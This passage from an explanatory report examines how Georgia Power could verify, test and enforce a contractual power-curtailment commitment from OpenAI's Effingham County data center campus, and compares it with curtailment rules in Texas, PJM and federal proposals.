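| Several runs ended | 3,100 MW | 2,150 MW | 2,150 MW | 950 MW | Yes | 0 MW |
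| A new building opened that week | 2,600 MW | 3,200 MW | 2,300 MW | 300 MW | No | 900 MW |

Utilities can correct a baseline with readings from the hours just before the event, but then a customer with a day's warning can raise its demand that morning and appear to cut more. Federal regulators have penalized paper mills in Maine for doing something similar. The mills ran their own generators less while the grid operator was setting their baselines, so they seemed to need more grid power than they did. A campus could accidentally inflate its baseline by charging its batteries before the event.

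Customers can also agree on a baseline with the utility beforehand. Under a day-ahead pricing tariff, Georgia Power gives each customer a "customer baseline load" and applies the hourly price only to the difference between that baseline and actual use. Fixing the baseline in advance stops the customer from manipulating it on the day, but it can become outdated.

For a one-minute cut, the best baseline is the campus's draw just before the signal, since little else is likely to change in sixty seconds:

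*Fast cut = average draw in the minute before the signal − draw one minute after it*

That comparison is much weaker by the fourth hour, because jobs would have started and finished anyway. A contract that covers both peaks and sudden failures could use a firm level for peaks and this formula for failures.

### Why a billing meter is too slow

Utilities usually bill large customers on their average demand over 15 or 30 minutes. Suppose the campus is drawing 3,200 MW when the signal arrives at the start of a 15-minute interval. If it falls steadily to 2,200 MW within a minute and stays there, its average for the interval is 2,233 MW. If it instead does nothing for five minutes and then drops straight to 1,750 MW, its average is also 2,233 MW. The billing meter therefore records the same average for a prompt, orderly cut as for one that came five minutes late and was far too deep.

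To confirm that the campus cut its demand within a minute, Georgia Power would need telemetry every second or two from each point where the campus connects to the grid. A campus this large will probably have several such points, so the utility would have to add up readings taken at the same instant.

The campus's clock also has to match the utility's. If it ran 20 seconds behind, a 70-second response would appear to take 50 seconds. Satellite time signals can keep the two clocks within a tiny fraction of a second of each other, which is more than accurate enough.

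Both sides should log the signal as well. If Georgia Power sends it at 4:00:00 p.m., a network fault delays it until 4:00:40, and the campus finishes its cut at 4:01:30, the utility will have waited 90 seconds for a cut that took the campus 50. The contract has to state when timing starts and who is responsible for the delay. If the campus acknowledged the signal automatically, the utility would at least know within a second or two that it hadn't arrived.

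Power draw also fluctuates during training, so a single low reading is weak evidence of a cut. A sensible rule would require a ten-second average to reach the target within the minute and stay there. If the contract limits the use of batteries or generators, they need their own meters, because the main meter can't show whether the chips slowed down.

The customer shouldn't be the only source of the data. Spieler's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* reports that Oracle supplied the power telemetry for its own cluster in the Phoenix trial. That was reasonable for an experiment, but for a contract that replaces power stations, the readings should come from meters the utility owns or has checked.

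### Testing the cut

Before relying on the campus, Georgia Power could require an acceptance test with the site near full load. It would send a real signal over the normal link, time the response, and check that power fell steadily without overshooting. The campus would then hold the cut for as long as the contract requires, preferably on a hot afternoon when the cooling system is under strain, and raise its power again at the agreed ramp rate.

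Engineers could then repeat the short part of the test under worse conditions, for example with one communication link unplugged, the batteries nearly empty, or a single training run occupying most of the chips. They would need to run the full test again each time a new phase connected, because the original test wouldn't cover the new buildings. A major change to the control software would also be a good reason to repeat it.

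An acceptance test shows only that the cut worked on a day when everyone was ready. The curtailable load rider requires customers to demonstrate their cut once a year, but exempts those that fully complied with a real call in the most recent calendar year. That is probably enough for a factory cutting 200 kilowatts, since a failure would barely affect the grid, but a 1,000 MW cut should get more testing.

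By the same arithmetic as for London's 22 events, Georgia Power would need about 29 successes in a row to be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 10% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and about 300 to have the same confidence that it was below 1%. At one demonstration a year, even 29 would take decades.

Surprise tests would help, because managers couldn't fill the campus with easily paused jobs beforehand. The utility would choose the dates at random and tell nobody at OpenAI. By the earlier cost estimates, a 15-minute test would cost OpenAI about $1.7 million in lost computing, roughly half of it from restarting jobs. Four tests and ten real events a year would produce 29 results in about two years. The contract would have to count the tests toward the annual limit on cuts, or OpenAI would have good reason to object to them.

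### Has the work moved to another strained grid?

The meters in Effingham County would show the same cut whether OpenAI paused its jobs or sent them to a data center in the next state. Norris and colleagues count both shifting work elsewhere and running on-site generators as flexibility. Shifting work can help if the other grid has spare power.

But the other grid may be under just as much stress. Georgia Power shares generating capacity with its sister company Alabama Power. If OpenAI cut 1,000 MW in Georgia and 300 MW of that reappeared at a site in Alabama, the two utilities' shared system would gain only 700 MW. A heat wave can also cover most of the Southeast, so moving work to a neighboring utility could cause the same problem there.

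Georgia Power could check for this if OpenAI gave it a list of the sites that can take over the work, with their power readings during the event and in the hours before it. Records from the software that routes users' requests would show where the traffic went. The contract could forbid moving work to any grid that had declared its own emergency.

This would be much harder to enforce at sites OpenAI rents, where the building's meter may cover other tenants and the landlord has made no promise to Georgia Power. OpenAI might also object to showing a utility where it runs its models. An independent auditor could examine the records and report only how much power demand had moved and to which grids.

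### Penalties and lost discounts

Georgia Power's published riders give some idea of the penalties it could use. Besides the curtailable load rider, it has a second, the *Large Customer Owned Resiliency Rider Schedule* (2025), for customers that cut their grid demand by running their own equipment, such as generators. Slowing chips would not qualify under the second rider. Georgia Power normally gives 30 minutes' notice under both riders, and neither is known to apply to OpenAI.

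Customers on either rider earn credits worth 75% of the value of the power capacity that their cut replaces. If they don't comply, they can face what Georgia Power calls a "compliance incentive," which under the curtailable load rider depends on how much demand response the utility lost. If either side ends the arrangement, the customer may also have to repay credits it received beyond the value it provided, and cover up to five years of replacement capacity. (The rider for customers with their own equipment leaves the number of years to the individual agreement.)

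At the PJM capacity price used earlier, 1,000 MW is worth about $122 million a year. The credits would therefore come to about $91 million, and five years of replacement capacity would cost about $610 million. These sums are large enough to discourage OpenAI from abandoning the arrangement, but they may not stop it from ignoring a single call to cut power.

Suppose Georgia Power calls ten events in a year and withholds a tenth of the year's credits for each one the campus misses. Each failure would cost OpenAI about $9 million, but a four-hour cut would cost about $14 million in lost computing on the middle estimate, so OpenAI would save money by letting the chips run. The penalty would have to exceed about $3,600 for every megawatt-hour the campus failed to cut, or more than $8,000 on the high estimate, to remove that incentive. Withholding the whole year's credits after one deliberate failure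 would also work.

### Can Georgia Power disconnect the campus itself?

A penalty paid months later doesn't supply electricity on the day of the shortage, so the rider for customers with their own equipment also lets Georgia Power temporarily "interrupt service" to a customer who doesn't comply, "to achieve the required demand response." The curtailable load rider has no such clause, though the utility can remove the customer from the program. Georgia Power's general service rules also provide for cutting off customers who violate their contracts, according to the table of contents of its *Rules, Regulations and Rate Schedules for Electric Service* (2023). That remedy is better suited to unpaid bills than to a four-hour emergency.

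The utility would disconnect the load by opening circuit breakers, which takes less than a tenth of a second. Disconnecting 1,000 MW at once would cause a sudden drop like the one in Virginia, so the utility would have to do it in blocks. OpenAI would also want the pausable clusters on separate circuits, because otherwise the breakers might cut off storage and network equipment that the rest of the campus needs. Backup batteries could give jobs a few minutes to save their work before the chips lost power.

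It isn't clear whether Georgia Power can cut the OpenAI campus's power itself or can only call on the campus to reduce its demand. Its July announcement could mean either. In August the utility again said it could "reduce energy delivered," in an announcement carried by tEDmag, a trade magazine for electrical distributors. The repetition makes it less likely that the wording was a slip, but the phrase could still mean a right to call for a cut.

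The contract most likely combines the two, as the rider for customers with their own equipment does. Georgia Power would send a signal, OpenAI's software would make the cut, and the utility could open breakers if nothing happened. That would fit the utility's wording and OpenAI's promise that the site will "proactively" reduce its consumption. But this is an inference from another program's terms, and the public documents show only that Georgia Power can call for a cut.

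### What outsiders can check in Georgia

Outsiders can't read the contract because Georgia Power filed it as a "trade secret in its entirety," citing competitive information and a nondisclosure agreement. On August 27, the day after the contract cleared review, Haswell (2026) sent the signed version to the Georgia Public Service Commission on the utility's behalf (*Executed Large Load Contract Filing*). The one-page cover letter lists the size as 3,210 MW, slightly more than the announced figure.

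The commission's staff have seen more, and they pressed for changes. Georgia Power first filed the contract on July 15. *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026) reports that on August 13, a day before the deadline, utilities director Tom Bond told the commissioners his staff would object unless the company agreed to changes. It would have been the first objection under the new rules. Georgia Power extended the review that day and agreed to new terms two weeks later.

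Those terms deal with money, though. The rules let the Georgia Public Service Commission's staff object when a contract doesn't adequately protect existing customers from the costs of serving the new customer. The statement they signed with the utility covers early termination, household bills and public reporting, but doesn't mention curtailment. Staff may have studied how the cut would work, but their approval isn't evidence that it will work.

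Georgia Power agreed to publish a summary of the contract within ten days, by September 5, and a report twice a year on how its data center customers are performing as a group. It doesn't have to include the terms of the cut in the summary or individual events in the reports. According to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026), Georgia Conservation Voters said the deal could be "the cutting edge" of data center regulation, but only if the commission enforces it in the 2028 rate case.

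Environmental groups had asked for much more. In a letter before the approval, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC, 2026), the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked the commission to publish the main terms of such contracts, including those on curtailment, and to have the commissioners vote on the largest ones, for example those above 500 MW. Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal conservation group, pointed out in The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026) that Georgia Power had redacted even facts that were already public, such as the site's location and peak demand.

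Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the price could weaken either company in its next negotiation, and describing the control network could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the notice period, the response time or the maximum number of hours a year. Georgia Power publishes the notice period for ordinary customers in its riders, though it leaves their maximum hours to private agreements.

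Public grid data can't reliably confirm the cut. The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for Southern Company's area. Georgia Power alone deploys about 22,000 MW, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025), so the full cut would be less than 5% of that and a smaller share of the regional total. A four-hour cut might cause a visible drop, but changes in the weather could hide it, and hourly data can't show whether the response took one minute or twenty.

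OpenAI's promised audit could be more useful. In its July post, OpenAI commits to an annual public audit in which an independent firm checks whether the project is keeping its promises. One of those promises is to reduce power before residential customers are affected, so the cut should fall within the audit's scope. OpenAI has not yet named the firm, the start date or what will be measured, though it plans a "Georgia Community Compact" with specific commitments and ways to check them.

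To be useful, the audit would have to list every call to cut power, including the failures, and give for each one the time of the signal, the readings from Georgia Power's meters, and any work moved to other sites. The auditor would need the utility's cooperation, because a check based only on OpenAI's data wouldn't be independent. If the audit reported only that OpenAI had "met its demand response obligations," readers who couldn't see the contract would learn very little.

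### Rules that compel cuts

OpenAI signed its Georgia commitment voluntarily, but governments and grid operators elsewhere have started to require large customers to cut their power demand.

Texas has gone furthest with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, which requires data centers to reduce their consumption or disconnect when utilities ask them to during load shedding (forced disconnection). It covers new loads of 75 MW or more, according to Compute Law Blog's *Demand response and curtailment for large AI data centers*, an unsigned guide from the spring of 2026. The law is in force, but it applies in a much rarer situation than the one Georgia Power describes, since most years have many hours of high demand and no forced disconnections.

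**PJM** took a similar position in July 2026. After an auction failed to secure enough generating capacity, it announced that it would cut off data centers and other large users during shortages, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Manton Reece. An earlier PJM proposal, described by Compute Law Blog, would have created a class of customers above 50 MW whose power the operator could curtail without paying them. It is unclear whether the July decision kept that threshold or when it would take effect. PJM generally needs FERC approval to change its market rules.

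**Federal measures** are less direct. FERC has demanded that grid operators justify or reform their connection procedures, but that demand doesn't require any data center to cut its power. A separate federal rule, with a threshold of 20 MW, was still pending in the spring. The Senate permitting bill would only allow states to require cuts. It was also pending when Geman reported on it on November 2, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

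| Measure | Who must cut | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia contract | OpenAI's campus, by up to 1,000 MW | Times of high demand | Signed in August, with first power due in 2028 |
| Texas law | New loads of 75 MW or more | During forced disconnections | In force |
| PJM decision | Data centers and other large users | During power shortages | Announced in July, start date unclear |
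| FERC's demand to grid operators | Nobody directly | Not applicable | Operators must justify or reform their procedures |
| Senate permitting bill | Whoever a state chooses | As the state decides | Pending at last report |

The Texas and PJM rules don't apply in Georgia, and Georgia Power isn't part of a regional market like PJM. The Effingham County campus's duty to cut power at peak times therefore seems to come only from the contract. In Texas, a future OpenAI campus that took 75 MW or more from the grid would have to cut its power in the worst emergencies with or without the Grid Protectors pledge. The pledge would add something there only if OpenAI agreed to cut earlier, more often or faster than the law requires.
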